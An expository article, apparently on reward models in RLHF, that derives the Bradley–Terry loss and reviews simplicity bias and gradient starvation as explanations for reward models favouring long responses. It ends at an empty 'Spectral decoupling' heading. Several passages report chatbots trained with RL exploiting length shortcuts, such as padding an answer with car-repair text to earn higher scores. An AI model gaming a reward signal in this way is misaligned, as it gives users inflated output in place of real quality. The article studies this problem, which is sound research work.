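# Simplicity bias and gradient starvation as explanations for reward model shortcuts

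## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and why length is the test case

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, meant to track how much people would like that response. Chatbot developers build reward models because helpfulness is hard to write down as a rule, but people can usually pick the better of two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare responses, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its responses earn higher scores. Reward models are also used to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026, *One Bias After Another*).

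Errors in the score therefore affect whatever the developer builds on it. Reward models repeatedly make the error of giving high scores for superficial cues, of which length is the best documented. Two ideas from the general theory of neural networks, simplicity bias and gradient starvation, might explain why. Judging whether they do requires knowing how a reward model turns comparisons into scores.

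### From a language model to a score

The usual starting point is a language model that already exists. At each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of a word) its last layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which the model would ordinarily predict what comes next. To make a reward model, the developer attaches a linear head, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural propriety, has a typical set-up. It starts from two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and computes

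$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y) + b,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the hidden state at the last real token, $w$ the weights of the head and $b$ a constant. The head starts from random values, and training then changes both the head and the whole language model underneath it.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers take the score from the final token and discard the outputs at all earlier tokens. Anything that affects the score, whether a sound argument or a page of padding, must therefore be represented in the vector at that one token. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers also make only a single pass through the data, because further passes lead to overfitting. A feature that a network would learn only late in training may therefore not be learned at all.

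### The Bradley–Terry loss and its gradient

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. To get from such labels to scores, developers borrow a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, the sort of data that a series of matches between players produces. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and it beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$, and the probability becomes

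$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about annotators. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. Disagreement between annotators is then noise around the true value. A preference for long answers that most annotators share breaks this assumption because it does not average out, so a model fitted to their labels will treat it as part of the value.

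The margin, $m$, is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls towards zero as the margin grows.

The gradient of this loss takes three short steps. The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. With a linear head the constant $b$ cancels, which leaves $m = w^\top(h^+ - h^-)$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states of the chosen and the rejected response. The derivative of the margin with respect to $w$ is then simply $h^+ - h^-$. Multiplying the two gives

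$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\,\bigl(1-\sigma(m)\bigr)\,(h^+ - h^-).$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the pair's residual weight, which scales how strongly the pair still affects the parameters. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and about 0.95 when it trails by 3. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore has almost no further effect on training. This also applies to the parameters below the head, because the chain rule multiplies their gradient by the same factor.

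This is logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label $z$ (1 or 0) from an input vector $u$ as $\sigma(w^\top u)$ and has gradient $-(z-\sigma(w^\top u))\,u$. The two gradients are the same when $u = h^+ - h^-$ and $z = 1$. Every label can be 1 because putting the rejected response first changes the sign of $u$ and makes $z$ 0, which leaves the gradient the same. Sun and colleagues trace the equivalence to work by Springall in 1973. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, also find it in direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model, provided that the log-probabilities of responses are linear in fixed features.

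Under this equivalence, a property on which the two responses do not differ cancels out of $h^+ - h^-$, so the pair does not affect that property's weight. But logistic regression treats its inputs as fixed, whereas fine-tuning a language model changes the hidden states along with the head. Results proved about logistic regression therefore hold exactly for a head trained on a frozen language model, and only by analogy for the usual reward model.

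### Core features and shortcuts

Suppose someone asks what four pens cost at three dollars each. One response answers twelve dollars in ten words. Another takes 170 words to restate the question, explain multiplication, and answer fourteen dollars. The short response is better because it is correct. Correctness here is a core feature, a property that makes a response better. Length is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data without making responses better and the model comes to rely on it.

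A head with two inputs, correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words, shows how such a pair affects training. The chosen response is $(1,\ 0.1)$ and the rejected one is $(0,\ 1.7)$, so the difference is $(1,\ -1.6)$. If both weights start at zero, training on the pair raises the weight on correctness and lowers the weight on length. If the head already has a weight of 1 on length and none on correctness, the margin is $-1.6$ and the residual weight is 0.83, so the correction is strong. If the right answer is instead the longer one, with difference $(1,\ 1.6)$, the same head ranks the pair correctly, but only because of length. The residual weight is then 0.17, and the update to the correctness weight is about a third of what it would be if both weights were zero.

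*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a less artificial case. A user asked a chatbot to use the saying "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote one sentence that did so. After reinforcement learning against an ordinary reward model, it wrote a longer answer about car repairs, with the saying tacked on as a second sentence.

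Length is harder to classify as a core feature or a shortcut than a stray formatting mark is, because a longer answer often does contain more information. Moya and colleagues draw the line by assumption, treating a feature as spurious if changing it alone would not change annotators' preferences. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, instead use a statistical test that counts a feature as spurious if the true quality of a response does not depend on it, given the prompt and all the response's other features. They concede that length may not count as spurious by that test, because it is partly informative about quality.

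Fein and colleagues collected correct answers to school arithmetic problems (171 words on average), incorrect answers (184 words) and padded versions of the correct answers (477 words). By their standard, a reward model should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. This allows length to affect the score when it adds content, and treats as a fault only the part of the score that changes with length while correctness stays the same.

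### Length in the labels and length in the scores

Researchers use length as the test case for shortcuts largely because a program can count tokens without any annotator and an experimenter can pad an answer without making it wrong. Length also matters a good deal in practice. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots against learned reward models on three datasets, and on one of them the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. Chatbots did about as well when the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward for closeness to a longer target length. In simulated human comparisons with the starting model, the chatbots trained only on length won 56% of the time on one dataset and 64% on another, compared with 58% and 63% for those trained with the learned reward models.

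All three datasets concern helpfulness, but their labels come from different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions, labelled by human annotators. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites, with the chosen answer determined by users' upvotes. *StackExchange Paired*, a public version of this material, pairs a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one and takes at most ten pairs per question. RLCD has 40,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. A language model writes one response under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions to be unhelpful, and the label is based on those instructions rather than on a comparison of the responses.

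Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-7B into a reward model on each dataset and measured length agreement and length correlation. Length agreement is the share of preference pairs in which the longer response was chosen. For length correlation, they computed the correlation between length and the reward model's score within sets of eight generated responses to the same prompt, then averaged across sets.

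| Dataset | Length agreement in the labels | Length correlation of the scores | Accuracy of the reward model on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 61.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 70% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 80% |

On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would beat chance by less than six percentage points, yet the reward model's scores follow length closely. Of the datasets compared, WebGPT has the weakest length cue in its labels, but its reward model has the strongest length correlation.

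These numbers alone do not establish that training amplified a weak cue into a strong one, partly because the two measures have different scales. No relation is 50% on one and 0 on the other. If score and length follow a joint normal distribution among the responses to a prompt, the longer of two responses gets the higher score with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This rough conversion turns correlations of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 into about 76%, 69% and 73%, compared with 56%, 60% and 63% in the preference data. The gap remains, but it is considerably smaller than it first appears.

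What remains could still arise without exaggeration, because labels are noisy and scores are not. A reward model that could detect only a response's length would do best on WebGPT by learning a small positive weight on length, giving the longer response a probability of about 56% in a typical pair. These predictions would not exaggerate the effect of length, but the model's scores would still have a correlation of exactly 1 with length, because correlation ignores the size of the weight. Showing exaggeration requires comparing a reward model's reliance on length with that of a statistically optimal predictor, and the table does not include that comparison.

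The two columns also describe different responses, since the first uses the pairs in the dataset and the second uses new text from a language model. Lamparth and colleagues stress that a reward model's measured reliance on a feature depends on both the model and the responses used to measure it, so the same model can yield different values on different text.

Not all reward models show a strong positive correlation between length and reward. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on harmlessness instead of helpfulness, the correlation was about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short and seldom harmful. In *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, the correlation was 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, and the longest candidate scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Fein and colleagues found length effects in all five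 reward models they tested, but several of the newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, gave padded answers lower scores. An adequate explanation has to account for this variation and for what happens when experimenters balance the pairs by length.

There are four possible explanations for a reward model's reliance on length, and more than one could be true. The first is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and neglect harder ones. Length is simpler than correctness. The second is gradient starvation, in which one feature loses training signal because another already classifies the examples. Once length ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, the pair's residual weight shrinks, and the pair contributes little to learning correctness. The third is that the cause lies in the data, because length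 correlates with both the labels and real quality, so even the best fit to unlimited pairs would give it some weight. The fourth concerns the first steps of training, when every residual weight is close to one half and the updates follow the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, so the weight on the cue with the largest average difference grows fastest.

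## Simplicity bias and the easiest feature that predicts the label

Simplicity bias means that the weight a network gives a feature depends on the feature's availability as well as its predictivity. Predictivity is how often the feature agrees with the label. Availability, a term from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, whatever its predictivity. A feature that is available enough can outweigh one that predicts the label better but is harder to extract. In WebGPT, the longer answer wins only slightly more often than the shorter one, so a reward model trained on that data would give length little weight if only predictivity mattered.

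Researchers first discussed simplicity bias mostly as a benefit. Large networks can memorise random labels yet generalise well on real ones, and a tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions would explain why. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied the harm this tendency does when the data contain several predictive features of unequal difficulty.

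### Networks that rely on the worse feature

Each example in Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets is a list of 50 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. One number, the linear feature, is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold at zero separates the classes. The other 49 are slab features, on which the two classes occupy alternating bands, so separating them takes four thresholds for five bands and six for seven. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone, so the linear feature is simpler than any slab feature. In the basic version of the datasets, every feature predicts the label perfectly.

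To find out which features a trained network uses, the researchers randomise some of them at test time by replacing their values with values from other examples. A randomised feature keeps its usual distribution but is no longer related to the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended on the randomised features. If neither the accuracy nor the output scores change, the network did not use them.

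Randomising the linear feature reduced the networks to chance accuracy. Randomising all the slab features at once had no effect, even in a dataset with 249 of them. Networks trained again on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy from the slabs, so the slabs had been learnable. Image networks trained on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck also relied on the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs.

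These networks lost no accuracy, since the easy feature already predicted the label perfectly. In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues capped the linear feature's accuracy at 95% by drawing it from between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of the label for 10% of examples. They combined it with seven-band slabs that still predicted the label perfectly. Six fully connected networks of different sizes relied on the linear feature anyway and got about 5% of the test examples wrong. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

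Training accuracy in that experiment was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that the linear feature allows. The networks had apparently memorised most of the ambiguous training examples instead of learning the slabs that predict their labels. So a low training loss is poor evidence that a reward model has learned the better feature.

### What the proof for one hidden layer covers

Counting straight pieces works for features that an experimenter has designed, but nobody can list the features of a photograph or an essay in this way. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, therefore define simplicity bias without naming any features. Let $P$ be a projection that keeps only a few directions of the input and $P_\perp$ the projection that keeps all the others. A network $f$ has the bias if, for any two examples,

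$$f\bigl(Px^{(1)} + P_\perp x^{(2)}\bigr) \approx f\bigl(x^{(1)}\bigr),$$

and if a new network trained only on $P_\perp x$ still reaches high accuracy. In other words, a few directions determine the output even though the rest of the input contains enough information to do the job.

Their main theorem concerns data whose coordinates are independent of each other once the label is fixed. One coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold and a gap of at least $\gamma$ on either side. No other coordinate can do so with one threshold, but at least one can with a more complicated rule. Morwani and colleagues take an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through) and train it by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. If $\gamma \ge 1$, the training converges and some technical conditions hold,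 the network ends up as

$$f(x) \propto \mathrm{ReLU}(1+\gamma x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-\gamma x_1).$$

Only the easy coordinate $x_1$ appears, however many others there are. The proof uses Chizat and Bach's earlier result that this kind of training converges to the classifier with the largest margin for a fixed total amount of weight. Loosely, a coordinate with a wide gap between the classes yields more margin per unit of weight than one on which the classes interleave, because the network needs several partly cancelling hidden units to turn interleaved values into a score. The bias here is a property of the classifier that training converges to, regardless of how quickly it converges.

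The theorem as it stands does not apply to length. It requires the easy coordinate to classify every example correctly, which length is far from doing in the three helpfulness datasets. The condition $\gamma \ge 1$ also requires the easy coordinate to be large as well as simple, relative to other coordinates that take values such as −1, 0 and 1. The theorem does establish that the effect is not just an artifact of particular training settings.

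Morwani and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles reward modelling more closely. They froze an image network with 2,048 outputs, pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a small head with one hidden layer on top. One of their datasets was Waterbirds, which has pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, mostly against matching water or land backgrounds. The head was 91.9% accurate, and its predictions depended almost entirely on three directions in the network's output. Accuracy was still 91.5% when the researchers replaced everything else with values from another random image. A new head trained without those three directions also did well.

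A reward model's head is usually linear, and a linear head uses only one direction of the hidden state, because any change perpendicular to its weights $w$ leaves the score unchanged. A linear head therefore always meets the first half of the definition. The open question is whether the directions it ignores contain better information about quality than the one it uses.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

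In Shah's datasets, the only difference the experimenter controls between the easy feature and the hard ones is the shape of the boundary. Hermann and colleagues built a dataset in which they could adjust a feature's predictivity and availability independently, and compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data.

Each example has two hidden values, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Both are normally distributed around a mean of $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and the size of $\mu$ fixes the predictivity. A feature with predictivity 0.9 has $\mu = 1.28$, and one with predictivity 0.85 has $\mu = 1.04$. The network never receives the two values directly. Its input is a vector of 100 numbers,

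$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and the factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each value shows up in the input. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label. The researchers could also reduce a feature's availability by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network first.

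The comparison with an optimal classifier is necessary because some reliance on a shortcut can be correct. The two hidden values are correlated within each class (0.6 in these experiments), so each contains information about the noise in the other. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.9, the optimal linear classifier gives the shortcut about 40% of the core feature's weight. If the shortcut's predictivity falls below about 0.78, its optimal weight becomes negative, even though it still agrees with the label most of the time. Predictivity alone does not determine how much an ideal reward model should use length, or even in which direction.

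Hermann and colleagues score a model's reliance from −1 (core feature only) to +1 (shortcut only), using 900 test points spread evenly over all combinations of the two features' values. They define shortcut bias as the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's. When the features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more available one. They also favoured a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. The bias grew with network depth and was larger with ReLU or tanh units than with linear ones. In an image version, a standard image network likewise relied on whichever of two coloured shapes covered more pixels, even when the larger shape was the worse predictor.

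For very wide networks with one hidden layer, the researchers derived a rule. Write $a_i$ for the availability factor of feature $i$. A linear network has no preference for the more available feature. A ReLU network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 exactly when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2,$$

so availability and predictivity can trade off against each other. To get a sense of scale, suppose that a core feature of responses predicted the label 70% of the time, which corresponds to $\mu = 0.52$. Length on WebGPT, at 55.7%, has $\mu = 0.14$, and it would dominate if it were more than about 3.7 times as available. Nobody knows the real ratio in a reward model.

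The derivation uses a quadratic approximation of the network's behaviour and assumes little variation within each class. It measures reliance on a feature by how the network's predictions respond when that feature is rescaled, and the responses for the two features differ only in their ninth and higher derivatives. The derivation therefore supports the direction of the bias much better than its size.

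For natural images, Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers on Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose for birds on matching backgrounds and fell for birds on mismatched ones, far more than it would for an optimal classifier. The same happened with photographs of faces, where classifiers predicted an attractiveness label and the extra cue was smiling.

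The researchers concluded by elimination that the background must be more available than the bird. This reasoning could be criticized as circular, since it would attribute any excess reliance on a feature to availability. To address this, they manipulated availability directly. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

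### Kernels and parities in 2026

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proposes a way to measure availability without first seeing what the network ends up using, which would remove the circularity altogether. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at each, and it measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on the other. For a very wide network trained with squared error, the kernel stays fixed, so the part of the error along its $i$-th eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the training time. The network therefore learns label patterns that line up with large-eigenvalue eigenvectors first.

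Lim and colleagues define availability as the degree to which a labelling of the training examples lines up with those top eigenvectors. For an image network on Waterbirds and on a dataset of faces, the shortcut labelling scored higher than the true one. When they added a small patch to handwritten digits as a shortcut, availability rose with the size of the patch. However, they chose the shortcut labelling for the natural images by inspecting what a trained network predicted, so part of the circularity remains. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true label.

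Their theory covers linear networks on data that fall into clusters, with large clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label and small ones in which it does not. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and training with squared error has converged, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{s + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ its centre and $s$ the average variance within clusters. With no variance the share cancels out, and large and small clusters count equally. With $s = 0.5$ and centres at distance 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one holding 5% gets 0.09. A penalty on large outputs, which some researchers use against shortcuts, does not remove this imbalance.

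The apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found no bias in linear networks, comes from different setups. They assumed small variance and studied the effect of rescaling a feature, whereas Lim and colleagues allowed large variance and studied the effect of making some examples more common. More important, Lim and colleagues note that their formula describes the best linear fit to the data by squared error. The final imbalance in their theory is therefore at least as much evidence for the statistical explanation as for simplicity bias, which requires a network to rely on a feature more than the best fit does.

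*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) tests the trade-off on transformers, the architecture of language models, and on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks. The features are noisy parities. A $k$-parity takes a string of $d$ bits and returns whether the sum of a hidden subset of $k$ of them is odd. Here $k$ is half of $d$. If $d$ is 4 and the hidden bits are the first and third, the answer is 1 when exactly one of those two bits is 1. No single bit gives any information about the answer, and the number of possible subsets grows quickly with $d$, so longer strings make the feature less available. Each feature gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, which sets its predictivity.

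In one experiment, Paren combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one hard feature that was always right. If the easy features' errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures struggled to use the hard feature once it had at least 10 bits, or at least 14 when the easy features had only 2 bits each. A 16-bit parity on its own was learnable from 8,000 examples. This looks like Shah's result in a transformer, although the extra input bits also make the hard feature harder to find.

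Other results in the same paper limit the conclusion. When Paren used two features and at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better one in every case he tried. When he drew new examples at every training step, the transformer often did worse with the five easy features present. But it also failed on parities of 12 bits or more when the data had no easy feature, so a shortcut cannot explain that failure. With a single noisy feature, the transformers did better than the MLPs when predictivity was low and worse when availability was low. The models in *Sometimes less is more* are small, and the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, so the difference between architectures is suggestive at best.

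### Which kind of simplicity length has

These experiments use different definitions of "simple", and length may not meet all of them. Under the most common definition, a feature is simple if a linear function of the network's internal state gives its value, and there is direct evidence that length qualifies. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), linear probes on the frozen hidden states of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted how long the model's own answer would be. On natural-language datasets, their error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of a statistical baseline. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes hidden units that control output length when researchers scale them up or down, although this worked poorly in models with one common variant of attention.

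Both works concern a model that is writing an answer, while a reward model reads a finished one. In five reward models, Fein and colleagues averaged the final hidden state over padded correct answers, subtracted the average over concise correct answers, and removed the resulting direction from the hidden state before computing the score. This significantly reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy on the concise answers. The same method worked for a bias against expressions of uncertainty, but not for sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Reward models evidently pick up some biases that are not simple in the linear sense, and simplicity bias would have to explain those in some other way.

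Length should also be easy for the reward model to detect because both responses in a preference pair follow the same prompt. The difference in their lengths therefore equals the difference in the positions of their last tokens, where the head computes the score.

By Shah's definition, the rule "the longer response wins" is as simple as possible because its boundary is one straight line in the plane of the two lengths. If people prefer a moderate length, the rule that matches their preferences is less simple. Suppose a response's value falls with the square of its distance from an ideal length $L$. Two responses of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ are then equally good when $(l_1 - l_2)(l_1 + l_2 - 2L) = 0$, which describes two crossing lines. A reward model with a strong simplicity bias might still learn that the longer response wins, and keep rewarding length beyond the ideal.

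Length also counts as simple if simplicity means having a short description, because a program only has to count the tokens and pick the larger number. No comparably short program judges whether an arbitrary answer is correct. But a function with a short description can still be hard to learn. A parity function can be described with just a list of bits, yet it is a standard example of a function that is hard to learn by gradient training. Paren expects the various measures of simplicity to agree on natural data, because all of them track how much information it takes to specify a function, but they disagree in his own test case.

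Under another definition, from the study of functions of bit strings, a function is simple if changing one input bit rarely changes the output. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that transformers are biased towards these low-sensitivity functions and therefore fail to learn some others from noisy inputs. Correctness is more sensitive than length in this sense, because replacing "twelve" with "fourteen" in the answer about four pens makes it wrong without changing its length in words.

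How fast a feature is learned depends on the network and cannot be determined from the feature alone. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained ten kinds of model to tell apart pairs of image classes and found that the ranking of pairs by difficulty varied considerably between models. The distance between the average images of two classes explained only about 6% of the variation in difficulty. Whether length is learned fast therefore depends on the particular language model at the start of reward training. One could test this with Lim and colleagues' measure, using "which response is longer" as the label, but they applied it only to image networks.

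### The argument applied to reward models

Simplicity bias can explain why reward models favour length only if length is easy for the network to extract, quality is harder to extract, and training gives an easily extracted feature more weight than its ability to predict the label justifies.

The linear probes and the success of removing a single direction are good evidence that length is an available feature. The measurements come from models that were generating text or had already been through reward training, so it is still an assumption, though a mild one, that length is equally easy to read at the first step of reward training.

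Simplicity bias can explain why length has a large effect on a reward model's scores, but the sign of the effect has to come from the labels, because preferring the shorter response is just as simple a rule as preferring the longer one. Some reward models do penalise length, such as the one that Singhal and colleagues trained on harmlessness. The labels usually favour longer responses, and Lamparth and colleagues list nine studies, published between 2020 and 2026, in which reward models tracked length independently of content quality.

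The claim that quality is less available is mostly an assumption. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features tend to be simple. The best direct evidence comes from the oldest reward model that Fein and colleagues tested, which is built on DeBERTa, a relatively small language model. It could not tell correct from incorrect answers to school arithmetic problems better than chance, yet it usually preferred a correct answer once someone had padded it. Length was evidently available to that model, but correctness was not. Other reward models in the study did better than chance, and a large language model may already represent correctness, relevance or politeness in a form that a reward head can read easily. Quality also consists of many features, some of which are probably no harder to detect than length, such as whether a response is in the language of the question.

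Researchers have measured the extra weight that training gives to available features in small networks and image classifiers, where the optimal classifier is known or can be approximated. Nobody knows the optimal predictor for preference data, so it is much harder to establish that a reward model relies on length more than that predictor would. Hermann and colleagues found a clear bias only in networks with nonlinear units, so the theory predicts that a linear head on a frozen language model will rely on length little more than the best linear head would, and that any large excess will appear only when training also changes the layers underneath.

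Paren's experiments with two features suggest that the excess should also shrink as the number of training pairs grows. The three helpfulness datasets in Singhal and colleagues' study are consistent with this, since the length correlation was highest with WebGPT, the smallest, and lowest with Stack, the largest. But the datasets also differ in subject matter and label source, and three datasets are too few to separate these influences from size.

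## Gradient starvation and the features learned too late

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network ends up using, but not why it stops there. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks never used the slab features, even though these were learnable and would have raised test accuracy. Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for this. Each example's gradient is scaled by a residual weight, which in ordinary classification is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once an easy feature lets the network classify most examples confidently, those examples have residual weights near zero and contribute little to learning their other features.

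### Bright dogs and dark cats

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term. They analysed a network with one hidden layer and a dataset in which every example of one class contains a feature $x_1$, but only a fraction $f$ of them also contain a feature $x_2$. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so $x_2$ is a perfectly reliable sign whenever it is present. Suppose that training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Under some assumptions about the data and the starting weights, an example that contains only $x_2$ then gets a probability of at most

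$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-f\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}.$$

With $f = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the network assigns 99.99% probability to the correct label when an example contains only $x_1$, and at most 72% when it contains only $x_2$.

Two effects slow the learning of $x_2$. Few examples contain it, so its weight gets few updates. Those examples also contain $x_1$, so their residual weights shrink as the network learns $x_1$. Only the second effect is starvation in the sense that matters for reward models. The proof of the bound does not isolate that effect. It shows that the weight on $x_1$ always stays at least $1/f$ times the weight on $x_2$, which follows from how rare $x_2$ is.

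Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. It correctly classified every altered test photograph but only 43.2% of the originals, which is worse than guessing. The network had evidently learned to use brightness and little else. The researchers took this as gradient starvation by the most frequent feature, but simplicity bias predicts the same accuracies, since brightness is also far easier to extract than whiskers or ears.

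### Theorem 2 and the kernel regime

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, replaced frequency with a more general notion of a feature's strength. Their opening example has two classes of points in the plane, shaped like interlocking crescent moons. When no straight line separates the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network then separates them along the horizontal axis alone, with a boundary very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

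The theory assumes a very wide network in the kernel regime, where the output is a linear function of the parameters. Let $\theta$ be the change in the parameters since the start of training, let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose row $i$ is the gradient of the output on example $i$, and let $Y$ be the diagonal matrix of the examples' labels (+1 or −1). An example's margin is its label times the network's output, so the vector of margins is $m = Y\Phi\theta$.

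Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, here $Y\Phi = USV^\top$. Pezeshki and colleagues define feature $j$ as the $j$-th row of $V^\top$, which is a direction in parameter space. Its strength is the singular value $s_j$, and the entry $u_{ij}$ of $U$ gives how much of the feature example $i$ contains. The network's response to feature $j$ is $z_j$, with $z = SV^\top\theta$. Substituting this into the formula for the margins gives

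$$m_i = \sum_j u_{ij}\,z_j,$$

so an example's margin is the sum of the network's responses to the features, weighted by how much of each feature the example contains.

Training minimises the logistic loss plus a weight-decay penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. Write $g_i = 1-\sigma(m_i)$ for the residual weight of example $i$. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means that $c\,\theta$ equals the sum of the rows of $Y\Phi$ weighted by $g_i$. The response to feature $j$ is therefore

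$$z_j^* = \frac{s_j^2}{c}\sum_i u_{ij}\,g_i.$$

In this equation, if another feature raises the margins of the examples that contain feature $j$, the residual weights of those examples fall, and so does the response to feature $j$. By definition, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if $dz_j^*/d(s_i^2) < 0$, meaning that strengthening feature $i$ lowers the trained network's response to feature $j$.

Theorem 2 proves this for two features that overlap slightly. Example 1 consists mostly of feature 1, example 2 mostly of feature 2, and a small number $\delta$ sets how much of each feature appears in the other example. If $s_1^2 > s_2^2$, then $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2) < 0$. With no overlap, the features do not affect each other. The proof keeps only first-order terms in $\delta$ and assumes weak weight decay.

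The theorem gives the direction of the effect, but the effect can be modest. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate their theory with two examples in which the overlap is large ($\delta = 0.6$), the strength of feature 2 is fixed at 2, and the strength of feature 1 rises from 2 to 6. With a weight-decay coefficient of 1, solving the equations above shows that the response to feature 1 rises from 1.46 to 3.62, while the response to feature 2 falls by about a quarter, from 0.21 to 0.16. The theorem alone therefore does not explain why starvation was so severe in the two-moon network, which lost almost all of its vertical feature.

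Theorem 2 also concerns the endpoint of training. The penalised loss has a single minimum in the kernel regime, and a network reaches it whichever feature it learns first. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to short training runs, even though people usually explain starvation as a matter of timing. Singular directions also need not match properties that people would recognise, and length or correctness could be spread over many of them.

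The loss matters too. A kernel-regime network trained with squared error learns each direction at its own pace, regardless of the others, as in Lim and colleagues' analysis. A logistic loss, such as the Bradley–Terry loss, instead couples the directions through the residual weights.

### Spectral decoupling

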